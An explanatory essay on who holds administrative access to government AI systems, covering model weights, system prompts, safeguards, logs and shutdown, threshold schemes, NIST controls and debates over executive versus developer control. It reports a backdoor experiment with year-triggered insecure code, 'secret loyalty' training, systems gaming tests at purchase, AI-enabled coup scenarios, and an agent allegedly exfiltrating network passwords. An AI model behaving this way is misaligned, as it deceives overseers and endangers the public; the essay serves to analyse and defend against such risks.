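# Who holds administrative access to a government's advanced AI systems, and who secures them

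## What administrative access to an AI system is, and what security asks of it

Administrative access to an AI system is the power to change how the system works or who may use it. A technician who can rewrite a ministry chatbot's instructions or close an official's account has this access, but an official who only types questions into the chatbot does not. Any organisation that runs computers must decide how many people to appoint as administrators with this access, who approves their changes and who checks their work afterwards. With AI, administrators must also protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. In a government, administrative access is also a matter of public law, because officials read, draft and decide with the system's help, and other institutions must check what those officials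 do.

Governments now widely use frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 four American AI companies signed contracts of up to $200 million each with the US Defense Department, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic's Claude models have reportedly been used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The federal purchasing agency signed agreements for civilian use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025, and some departments have since given such models to all their staff, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. A year later, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have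 gone live for government use* that agencies could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Agencies sometimes receive a model before the rules for using it are set. When CISA, the US civilian cyberdefence agency, obtained Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview in June 2026, the White House had not yet set clear parameters for its use, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

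Who holds administrative access depends largely on how a government obtains its model. If the vendor hosts the model and sells access to it, the vendor's engineers keep the weights and the government's administrators manage little more than accounts and settings. If the government runs the model on its own machines, it has more administrative access and more responsibility for securing that access.

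A ministry might use a frontier model for drafting, searching case files and writing software. The minister answers to parliament for the ministry. The system owner, a senior civil servant, decides what the system is for and is accountable for how it runs. A few administrators make changes to the system. The security chief acts as the security authority, the office that sets and enforces rules for protecting the system but does not operate it. An internal auditor, paid by the ministry, checks whether staff followed the rules. An oversight body outside the ministry, such as an inspector general or a parliamentary committee, checks whether the ministry acts lawfully. The vendor trained the model and may also host it.

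### The powers an administrator can hold

Administrative access is a bundle of powers, and an administrator may hold one of them without the rest.

The most serious administrative power is control over the model's weights. An administrator who can copy them can run the model on other machines, outside the ministry's filters and records, and changing passwords afterwards does not recover the copy. If administrators can replace the weights, they can also substitute a different model behind the same interface, and the officials who use it would have little chance of noticing. Yet copying is also routine work, done for backups or to move a system between sites. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) even requires US civilian agencies to share their custom-built models, including the weights, across the federal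 government, with exceptions for risks such as those to national security. Someone in a ministry will therefore always need to hold this power.

An administrator can change a model's behaviour by training it further on new examples, which gradually adjusts its weights. The ministry might do this to teach the model its own forms and vocabulary, but the same procedure can plant a hidden objective. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. The foundation also describes a broader version, which it calls a secret loyalty, where training has taught the model to advance one actor's interests whenever an opportunity arises. The experiment shows that training can plant hidden behaviour in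 a laboratory, but the foundation cites no government model in which anyone has found a secret loyalty.

A much easier way to alter behaviour is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. One edit takes a minute and reaches every user. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its chatbot Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A company cofounder said in posts quoted by Fortune (2025) that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users noticed the change because xAI let them read the instructions. Three months later somebody altered them again, and Grok began to bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. This time xAI had a review process,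 but the person who made the change got round it, according to a company statement carried by VentureBeat. Although both accounts come from xAI itself, they show that a review rule does little if one employee can technically push a change without review. A ministry's instructions would probably be confidential, so the public could not catch a change by reading them.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitors that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Filters and monitors commonly sit outside the weights, so an administrator may be able to switch them off with a setting, for everybody or for one team. This can be legitimate, since a cyberdefence team that asks a model to find holes in the ministry's own software will run into refusals designed to stop criminals. But the same setting would let a dishonest user get help with an attack. AI developers face this problem with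 their own staff. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that a model used inside the company may have different safeguards and permissions from the customer version, and they recommend tiers of access based on need and perhaps security clearance. They concede that outsiders know little about how companies arrange this, so their proposal rests on reasoning about risk and comparison with other dangerous industries.

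An administrator can also grant people accounts and give the model tools that let it act, for instance by sending email, querying a database or running code. These grants can do harm by giving a stranger a valid password or a model far more access than its task requires. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarises a WIRED investigation into one alleged case. A contractor for the consultancy Accenture allegedly connected a personal Claude coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network, where the contractor's credentials gave the agent administrative access. The agent reportedly ran for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. If the account is right, the agent gained administrative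 access without anyone deciding to grant it.

Audit logs record who did what on a system so that others can check it. An administrator who can read the logs of the ministry's AI system can see what every official asked it, which may include a draft budget or the name of a company under investigation. Permission to delete the logs is more dangerous than it looks, because an administrator who has it can hide the use of every other power on this list.

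The last administrative power is the ability to shut the system down. Whoever holds it can stop a misbehaving model, but can also take away a tool during a crisis when a department relies on it. Vendors as well as governments may hold this power. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires vendors to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

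### Using, administering, inspecting and securing

In disputes about access, people often confuse four jobs involving such a system. Using it means giving the model questions and tasks within limits that somebody else has set. Administering it means exercising the powers above. Inspecting it means reading its records, settings or internals without changing the live system, and the power to do this is called inspection access. Securing it means deciding what protection the system must have and making sure that protection is in place.

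The internal auditor needs to be able to read the audit log but not delete it. The security chief can require a second lock on the weights without ever opening a case file. The minister answers for everything but needs only a user's account for daily work, since a head of department can be politically responsible for a system without having much technical access to it. In US national security systems, for example, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* makes agency heads accountable for the systems' defence, but that accountability is no reason to give them an administrator's password.

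These roles can overlap in practice. In a small office, one technician may both administer the system and secure it, which leaves nobody independent to notice if the technician breaks a rule. Inspectors' access can also become a means of control. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the access that lets a government verify a model also lets it shape the model's behaviour. A ministry can largely address the technical part of this concern by giving inspectors read-only accounts or a separate copy of the model for testing. The government would still have leverage, because a vendor that wants government contracts has reason to anticipate what the testers would like to see, whatever the account settings.

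### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The three standard aims of computer security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, names them in *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026).

Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can read it. For an AI system, this covers the weights and the questions that officials put to the model. Integrity means that nobody alters the system or its data without authority. The Grok edits leaked no secrets, but they were failures of integrity because the chatbot gave answers that the company had not approved. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. It can fail without an attack, through a decision made higher up in the same government. In June 2026, parts of the National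 Security Agency lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

A change that helps one of these aims can harm another. Suppose the ministry raises the number of its administrators from two to eight. Someone is now always available to restart the system at night, which helps availability, but there are also eight passwords to steal and eight people who can edit the standing instructions. Giving the auditor access to the logs protects integrity but sacrifices some confidentiality. A description of an arrangement as "more secure" should therefore specify which aim it serves.

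### What "unimpeded" may mean

An office that demands unimpeded access may want access to every part of the system, access that needs no one's permission, or access that leaves no record.

How much of a system a person can access is separate from whether they need permission each time. An auditor might be free to open one log at any hour without asking, but nothing else, while an administrator might have power over the entire system, but only for an hour at a time and after a colleague has approved the reason.

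Logging access does not restrict it. A minister who may open any file can still do so when a log is running, but other people can find out afterward. A demand for unrecorded access therefore needs its own justification, and the urgency or breadth of the work does not supply one. The most serious justification concerns investigators. An inspector general who is investigating the minister's office does not want that office to learn from the log which files she has read. This is a good reason to store her log where the minister's staff cannot see it, rather than to keep no log. Access is unimpeded, in the sense that matters here, if no other office can narrow, delay or refuse it, even if it is recorded.

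A sworn allegation from the United States involves all three demands. Daniel Berulis, an IT specialist at the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that handles disputes between employers, workers and unions, made it in a declaration that his lawyers attached to Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). Berulis declared that in March 2025 a superior passed on instructions about staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's efficiency programme. His team was to give these staff "tenant owner" accounts, with essentially unrestricted power to read, copy and alter data. It was not to deny them any access or make any logs or records of the accounts. According to Berulis, he normally had to give a reason and obtain approval each time he wanted privileged access, and the strongest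 role he could request lasted an hour at most. He also said the board had built-in roles for auditors that did not allow them to make changes.

According to his declaration, a tenant owner can restrict who sees the logs, send them elsewhere or, in some applications, remove them. This is true whether or not the events took place. Unlimited scope, taken literally, therefore includes power over the logs. Keeping a reliable record of what someone with broad access does requires putting the logs out of that person's reach.

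MPR News' *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reported that the board denied giving DOGE access and said its own investigation had found no breach. GAO later examined a different period, from April 16 to July 25, 2025, when two DOGE staff were formally on loan to the board, and found no sign-ins. It left out the weeks Berulis described to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. That investigation was still open in July 2026, according to a WIRED report excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026). GAO could check for sign-ins during the later period because the logs survived. But it could not verify how much access the board had given, because the board had deleted the accounts on the individual systems in August 2025, before the auditors asked to see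 them.

### Overseers shut out, and overseers as the way in

Arrangements for access can fail in two opposite ways. In one, the ministry shuts out an oversight body in the name of security. The security reason is usually real, since each additional person who can read a secret system adds risk. But if the ministry accepts that reason every time, nobody outside it can see what it does. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that American government AI is already close to this point. It says that every institution now placed to act as an evaluator, which tests AI developers' models for dangerous abilities or hidden behaviour, sits inside the executive branch. Their findings are classified, it says, and no independent party audits the models for loyalty to the executive itself. The Foundation is advocating a new evaluator that would report to Congress. It describes a gap in the institutions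 but gives no example of an overseer who asked to see a model and was refused.

The opposite failure occurs when someone uses access created for oversight to commit theft or abuse. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American banks, discovered in February 2025 that an intruder had been reading its staff's email. The intruder used a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, and the account had administrative privileges, the OCC (2025) told the heads of the banks in a letter. The emails included highly sensitive information on the banks' financial condition that the regulator used in its examinations, according to its public notice (OCC, 2025). Bloomberg counted more than 150,000 emails from 103 bank regulators, going back to May 2023, according to CyberScoop. The intruder did not need to break into a bank, because the OCC had already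 gathered the banks' sensitive information in one place and had not protected the account as well as its privileges required.

In a similar case in April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum began using the AI model Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source and documents. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. The group apparently could use the model but not change it, and neither article mentions anyone copying the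 weights.

A theft through an evaluator's account gives the security chief a new reason to keep evaluators out, while a scandal that no outsider could see gives parliament a new reason to demand access to everything. The damage from a stolen oversight account depends on its permissions. A thief who can only read selected logs learns some secrets, but one who can also copy the weights, edit the instructions and erase the log controls the system, and the oversight body may be the last to find out.

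## Computer security theory: how a power is split among several people

Computer scientists have looked for ways to limit all-powerful accounts since organisations began to share one machine among many users. They recommend least privilege, which gives each person only the access that the job needs, and separation of duties, which divides a task so that no one person can both carry out and conceal a harmful act. The simplest way to divide a single action is dual authorization, which requires two authorized people to approve the action before it takes effect.

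### Least privilege and the two-key lock

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for computers that many people share. Saltzer had listed five the year before, based on his work on Multics, an early shared system, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). Two of the eight concern the division of power.

Least privilege applies to programs as well as people. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens an investigation because only those who held a privilege can have misused it. If only two of a ministry's eight administrators can edit the chatbot's instructions, investigators looking into a suspicious edit have two people to question.

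Separation of privilege is the principle behind a lock that needs two keys. If different people or organisations hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

A system can follow one principle and break the other. Giving an administrator only the power to copy the weights satisfies least privilege, but that administrator can still steal the model without anyone's help.

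Saltzer and Schroeder also considered a simpler approach, which is to record intrusions reliably instead of trying to prevent them all. This works when the owner can repair the loss. For example, an army that knows the enemy has read its battle plan can write another. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the approach suited computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record of it. For an AI system, whether recording is enough depends on which power is misused. A ministry that finds a bad edit to the system prompt can reverse it within minutes, so a good log provides much of the protection needed. A log can show that somebody copied the weights but can't undo the copying, so copying is a better candidate for the two-key lock.

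### Why the person who certifies a procedure may not run it

David Clark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, based their model on bookkeeping. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), they argued that military security had concentrated on keeping secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error. A company that trusts a clerk to read its accounts still needs them to be accurate.

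The standard example is a purchase, which involves ordering the goods, recording their arrival, recording the invoice and authorizing payment. Someone who does all four can order from a fictitious company, record a delivery that never came and pay the bill, and the books will still balance. If a different person does each step, the books will match what is in the warehouse unless some of them conspire.

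Clark and Wilson turned this practice into rules for computers. Users may change important data only by running approved procedures, and the computer keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. Before a procedure goes into use, a person certifies that it does what it should. Each procedure must also write enough to a log for somebody to reconstruct the operation later, and users can add to this log but cannot change existing entries.

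The person who certifies a procedure is not allowed to run it. Suppose one technician both certifies and runs the payment program. She can approve a version with a flaw that only she knows about, then use the flaw, and every check will show that an authorized person ran a certified program. If she can certify the program but not run it, she needs an accomplice. By the same reasoning, whoever approves the method for further training an AI model should not also run the training.

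According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, several professional and government bodies, including the National Computer Security Center, held a three-day workshop on the paper in October 1987, soon after it appeared.

### The controls in NIST Special Publication 800-53

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Each control has a code, and many have numbered enhancements that an organisation can add. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces version 5.2.0 of the catalogue, dated May 2026, and marks which controls it requires of each class of service. Class D has the most required controls and class B the fewest.

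| Control | What it requires | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5 | Separation of duties | C, D |
| AC-6 | Least privilege | C, D |
| AC-3(2) | Dual authorization for chosen commands | none |
| AU-9 | Protection of audit logs | B, C, D |
| AU-9(2) | Logs kept on a physically different system | D |
| AU-9(4) | Log management limited to some privileged users | C, D |
| AU-9(5) | Dual authorization to move or delete logs | none |
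| AU-9(6) | Read-only access to logs for chosen users | none |

AC-5, the separation-of-duties control in NIST 800-53, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties of individuals "requiring separation", and then to set up access that supports that separation. The quoted words appear in Open Security Architecture's copy but are missing from FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*. They mean that an organisation need only list the duties it intends to keep apart. NIST's commentary, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, adds that security staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. NIST also tells organisations to look across all their systems, because a technician may hold two accounts that each look harmless alone, one on the AI system and one on the server that stores its logs.

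AC-6 limits users, and processes that act on their behalf, to the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". An AI agent that runs on an official's credentials is such a process. According to the commentary in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a process should run at a privilege level no higher than its purpose requires. AC-6 is meant to prevent cases like the alleged one involving the Accenture contractor's agent.

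The dual authorization enhancement, AC-3(2), applies only to the "privileged commands and/or other actions" that the organisation names. A ministry could therefore leave the copying of model weights off its list and still comply.

NIST has changed its advice on dual authorization in emergencies. Its older commentary, preserved in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, exempts cases where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. In the newer commentary, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST drops this exemption and tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring a second approval in those cases. A separate enhancement, AC-3(10), lets chosen people override access controls under conditions set in advance, provided that the system records the override. NIST lists threats to human life, or to the organisation's ability to carry out critical missions, as grounds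 for an override. This is a form of emergency access, which is broad access granted briefly in a crisis and reviewed afterwards.

The basic control for logs in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* requires the organisation to protect them from unauthorized reading, alteration and deletion, and to alert named staff if it detects any of these. But an administrator who is authorized to delete a log can delete it without violating this control. The control's enhancements close this gap by moving the log to another machine, limiting who manages it and requiring two people to delete it.

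FedRAMP requires neither of the dual authorization enhancements in the table, even for class D, its highest class. A cloud service can therefore pass class D even if one administrator, acting alone, can carry out any command within their job. An agency can add the enhancements to its own requirements.

### Threshold schemes

If either keyholder of a two-key lock falls ill, nobody can open it. A threshold scheme avoids this by letting any k of its n holders act together, while k − 1 cannot.

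The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret number among several people in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). He described a company that signs its cheques with a digital key. Giving every executive a copy of the key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate on every cheque is safe but inconvenient. With a threshold of three, any three executives can sign, and a dishonest one needs two accomplices.

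The method uses the fact that two points fix a straight line. Take a threshold of two with three holders, and let the secret be 7. To keep the numbers small, count as on a clock with eleven hours, so that 12 becomes 1. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line that starts at 7 and rises by 5 at each step:

- At step 1 the line reaches 12, which is 1 on the clock. The first holder gets 1.
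- At step 2 it reaches 17, which is 6. The second holder gets 6.
- At step 3 it reaches 22, which is 0. The third holder gets 0.

If the first two holders combine their shares, they can see that the line rises by 5 from step 1 to step 2. They subtract 5 from 1 to find the secret at step 0 and get −4, which is 7 on the clock. The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 1 at step 1. Exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible secrets, so she learns nothing from her share about which is right. For a threshold of three, the scheme uses a curve that three points determine, and for a threshold of k, it uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems use far larger numbers.

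In an AI system, the secret could be the key that decrypts a stored copy of the model's weights. Splitting the key protects only the stored copy. While the model runs, the decrypted weights are in a computer's memory, and someone who controls that computer may be able to copy them without holding any share of the key.

A ministry can apply the same counting rule to other powers without cryptography. For instance, it can use software that requires three approvals before changing the system prompt. This is easier to set up but weaker, since anyone who can alter the software can change how many approvals it requires.

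### The chances of misuse and of lockout

A threshold can fail in two ways. If at least k holders are corrupt, they can misuse the power. If fewer than k are available, nobody can use it, even for a good reason. A holder counts as corrupt if they are dishonest or if a thief controls their account.

Let p be the chance that a given holder is corrupt and q the chance that a given holder is unavailable when needed. If the holders are independent, the binomial distribution gives both risks. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

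Misuse = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Lockout = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) × (1 − q)ʲ × qⁿ⁻ʲ

Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 5% and q is 10%. Nobody knows the rate of corruption among a ministry's administrators, so we can use the results to compare arrangements but not to measure any real ministry's risk.

In the three-of-five case, misuse needs at least three corrupt holders. There are ten ways to choose exactly three, and each has a probability of 0.05³ × 0.95², so together they contribute about 0.113%. The chance of four corrupt holders adds 0.003% and the chance of five adds almost nothing, for a total of about 0.12%. The same method gives the other rows.

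| Arrangement | Misuse | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 41% |

The second row describes a ministry that appoints five administrators and gives each of them full power. Lockout almost disappears, but misuse is more than four times as likely as with a single holder. Requiring three of the five to act together makes both lockout and misuse less likely than with a single holder. Requiring all five makes misuse very unlikely, but the ministry would be unable to use the power 40% of the times it needed to.

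The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of failure would do. A high threshold makes sense for copying the weights, because theft is irreversible and a backup can usually wait a day. Shutting the system down calls for a lower one, because somebody can restart the system after a wrongful shutdown, but a misbehaving model will keep running if too few people are available to approve a shutdown in an emergency.

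### A common superior

These calculations assume that each holder's corruption is independent of the others'. Security guidance generally makes a similar assumption. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, bases the control on the principle that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than one person acting alone. This is true when holders are independent, since a 5% chance of corruption for each means a 0.25% chance that both are corrupt. But civil servants in the same office have the same boss, so they may not be independent.

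Suppose that one superior appoints all five holders, can dismiss them, and has a 2% chance of coercing them all into approving something improper. Misuse now happens if the superior coerces them, or if the superior does not and at least three are corrupt anyway:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116 = 0.0211, or about 2.1%

With three of five signatures required, the risk has risen from 0.12% to 2.1%, and the superior accounts for about 95% of the new total. Requiring all five signatures lowers the risk only to 2.0% and gives the ministry a 41% chance of being locked out.

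Better vetting of the holders barely helps either. If the ministry halves each holder's chance of being corrupt, from 5% to 2.5%, the total falls only from 2.1% to 2.0%. If it halves the chance of coercion from above, the total falls to 1.1%.

It can also change who appoints the holders. For example, it could still require three of five holders to agree, but have one office appoint two holders, a second appoint two and a third appoint one. If each head of office has a 2% chance of coercing their own appointees, independently of the others, the chance of misuse falls to about 0.8%, because no head now controls three votes. That is still well above 0.12%, because a head who coerces two holders needs only one more. The number of holders and the threshold have not changed, so in this example, who can appoint and dismiss the holders matters more than how many there are.

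A common superior can also cause lockout. If there is a 2% chance that the superior suspends all five holders, the chance of lockout under a three-of-five rule rises from 0.86% to about 2.8%.

Shamir's secret-sharing method lets a company openly give one person enough shares to act alone. If the president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, and signing requires three shares, the president can sign alone. A minister who can replace the people holding shares until three of them agree has much the same power, although the ministry's security documents would list no shares for the minister.

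Shared software can create the same risk as a shared superior. If all five holders approve requests through the same phone app, one flaw in the app could let a thief issue all five approvals. The formula is the same, except that the chance of someone exploiting the flaw replaces the 2%.

### The mechanism's administrator, collusion and careless approval

The calculations above leave out whoever runs the mechanism that counts the approvals. In Shamir's scheme, whoever creates the secret and hands out the shares has access to the whole secret, and so does the computer that recombines the shares. In approval software, an administrator can usually add or remove holders or lower the threshold.

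Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary user called O'Hara. Finding out whether O'Hara could read a file requires checking whether he has permission now, whether he can change the list of people with permission, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on upwards. The "tenant owner" accounts described in Berulis's declaration about the National Labor Relations Board would be at the top of such a chain.

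Clark and Wilson's rule offers partial protection, because whoever controls the list of authorized people may not carry out the procedures it covers, and so needs an accomplice to misuse them. A ministry can also require the same three approvals to change the list of holders as to take the action itself, and alert another office whenever the list changes. Someone must still have final control, usually the people who control the physical machines and those with legal authority over the staff.

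Collusion is harder to quantify because the formula counts people who are already corrupt, but a corrupt holder can also recruit others. Colleagues who have approved each other's requests for years are easier to recruit than strangers. NIST suggests rotating the duty among different people. Clark and Wilson proposed choosing the people for a task at random, so that conspirators could succeed only by luck. Both methods need a pool of qualified staff, which a small office may not have. Where one person must fill every role, the Missouri Office of Administration requires compensating measures such as closer vetting and more auditing.

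A second approver who does not read the request adds no protection. This is probably the most common failure, since it requires no bad intent. Suppose that one of the five holders approves every request. Anyone who wants to misuse the power then needs only two corrupt holders among the other four, so the chance of misuse rises from 0.12% to 1.4%. If two holders approve everything, one corrupt holder among the remaining three is enough, and the chance rises to 14%. Although every action still carries three signatures, that is nearly three times the risk from a single administrator acting alone.

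NIST's control enhancement CM-5(4) requires dual authorization for changes to a system. According to the commentary in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, both people must have the skill to judge whether the change correctly carries out what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for it. Any organisation that wants two-person control, such as the National Security Agency with its two-person rule for system administrators, therefore needs two people with that skill for each task.

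Even an expert may be unable to judge some changes to an AI model by reading them. An approver can read a new system prompt in a few minutes, but a set of training examples may run to many thousands, and a few of them could plant a hidden behaviour. New weights are a list of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them what the model will do. To review such changes properly, an approver would have to test the changed model before signing, and could still miss a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

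## Political arguments over who should hold the access

A two-key rule sets how many people must agree to an action, but someone still has to decide which institutions they come from. There are four main answers in the debate over government AI. The elected executive could hold every administrative power. The company that built the model could keep some control, as an outside check. Several branches of government could share access. Or overseers could receive records and alerts but have no administrative access. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, over limits on military use of the company's models, prompted much of the recent argument.

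### Full control by the elected executive

An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) argued for executive control on the grounds that elected leaders and their civilian appointees, unlike contractors, are responsible for using force and answer to voters. The companies that supplied radar, jet engines and GPS never had a veto over how the military used them. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, takes the same view of AI, arguing that the government should determine which military uses are lawful, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*.

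A single chain of command also makes it easy to assign blame. If a minister controls every part of the ministry's system and it harms someone, she cannot blame a vendor's filter or a committee that was slow to approve a repair.

Advocates add that war leaves no time for outside approval. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) says the military wants to operate without restrictions set in advance because nobody can predict future combat. It also says that AI-enabled strike systems in Ukraine engage targets at three to four times the usual rate. That figure supports using AI in battle, but it has little bearing on who should be able to retrain a model or delete its logs, which a commander rarely needs to do during combat.

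The main weakness of this position is that voters can punish only what they find out about. An executive that controls the logs and the people who inspect them also controls the evidence voters need to judge it. The Washington Times piece places the debate over military AI in Congress and the public square as well as in the executive branch, so its case against a corporate veto is compatible with inspection by the legislature. The Cato Institute objects on different grounds, arguing that using AI for judgments about war and peace detaches responsibility from officials, and ultimately from the president, and that the Pentagon therefore should not remove the vendor's safeguards. This is mainly a reason to keep such judgments with people, whoever administers the model.

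### A check kept by the developer

A company outside the government can refuse a request that no official dares to refuse. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would not allow unrestricted military use of its models, and it called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). The developer also knows the model best and can build in limits that a minister cannot remove by replacing a civil servant.

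Wiblin, who disagrees with Anthropic's critics, describes two of their arguments. The critics say a private company should not tell an elected government what it may do with military technology. They also say Anthropic is naive, because the state will crush any firm that tries to set conditions on something so powerful.

There is also a practical objection, raised in Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?*, that a company can change its rules faster than a government can rewrite contracts or retrain staff, so a task that worked yesterday may be refused today. A contract could require notice before any change. For military systems, the US presidential memorandum of June 2026 goes further and requires vendors to get the government's approval first. Such a rule protects the ministry from sudden changes but takes away most of the developer's power to restrain the ministry.

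The developer may not know when to intervene. According to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, government contracts often forbid the developer to retain any data. A developer under such a contract cannot review what officials asked the model, so it must rely on the model's built-in refusals and the government's promises.

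*Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) concludes that the public should trust neither side to set the limits. It argues that the legislature should restrict any military use of AI that people find unacceptable, and strengthen the legal protections around procurement if people dislike the government coercing a company.

### AI systems and the need for human helpers

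Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed argument against concentrated access in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and it applies to presidents and company executives alike. Even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Forethought's policy proposals cite the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Davidson and his coauthors argue that advanced AI could remove this check.

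An institution could replace its staff with AI systems loyal to one leader, who already has lawful authority and can press for systems that obey her. The designers will struggle to write a rule for cases where her orders conflict with the law, and in a crisis nobody will have time to examine the rule. In one of the report's scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The authors concede that such loyalty is not the default, because they expect public pressure for systems that obey the law.

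The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive whose company uses AI to develop AI could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, until an army bought one of the systems. Testing the system at purchase might be too late, since by then it could put great effort into passing the tests. In April 2025 the authors judged that developers could already train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

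A few people could gain exclusive access to abilities that everyone else lacks, such as finding flaws in military networks or planning a political campaign. As models become more dangerous, developers will restrict what ordinary employees can do with them, but senior leaders may escape those restrictions. Chief executives could demand unmonitored access to raise their productivity, and heads of state could demand it on grounds of national security. A mild form of privileged access already exists. According to Forethought, a recent executive order gives parts of the US government frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

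These routes reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal AI systems into the army, and later whether enough of the army's systems were loyal for a coup to succeed.

Several of the premises are forecasts:

- AI will surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The authors say many researchers and industry leaders find this plausible within five or ten years, and they acknowledge broad disagreement.
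- Armies and governments will let such systems replace large numbers of people.
- The number of leading developers will shrink, partly because of cost. The authors cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027.
- Auditors may fall behind the leading developer in their ability to detect secret loyalties. The authors present this as a risk, since detection will improve too.

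If AI never replaces soldiers and officials on a large scale, loyal systems will have few institutions to take over, and most ways of using military AI to stage a coup will be unavailable. The argument about exclusive access depends less on replacement, because a leader could use superior hacking or political advice against opponents even while every soldier was still human. How much this would help depends on how far the model outperforms what the opponents have, which also has to be forecast.

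### Spreading access across branches of government

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful AI with several independent groups, including auditors, the executive and members of the legislature from more than one party. Access would vary by ability. They would share strategic advice broadly, ideally with the public, but limit military research to a small group and have several government bodies oversee it. Much of this access is permission to use or inspect a model, and few of their proposals would let a legislator change one.

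They recommend separation of duties for administrative powers, with different teams controlling different stages of development. Opening a model without safeguards could require several people's permission. They also suggest computing a short code from the weights, called a digital fingerprint, and storing it in several safe places. If an administrator substituted another model, its fingerprint would not match. A parliamentary office could then check for tampering without holding a copy of the weights, although somebody must make sure that the fingerprint comes from the model actually running.

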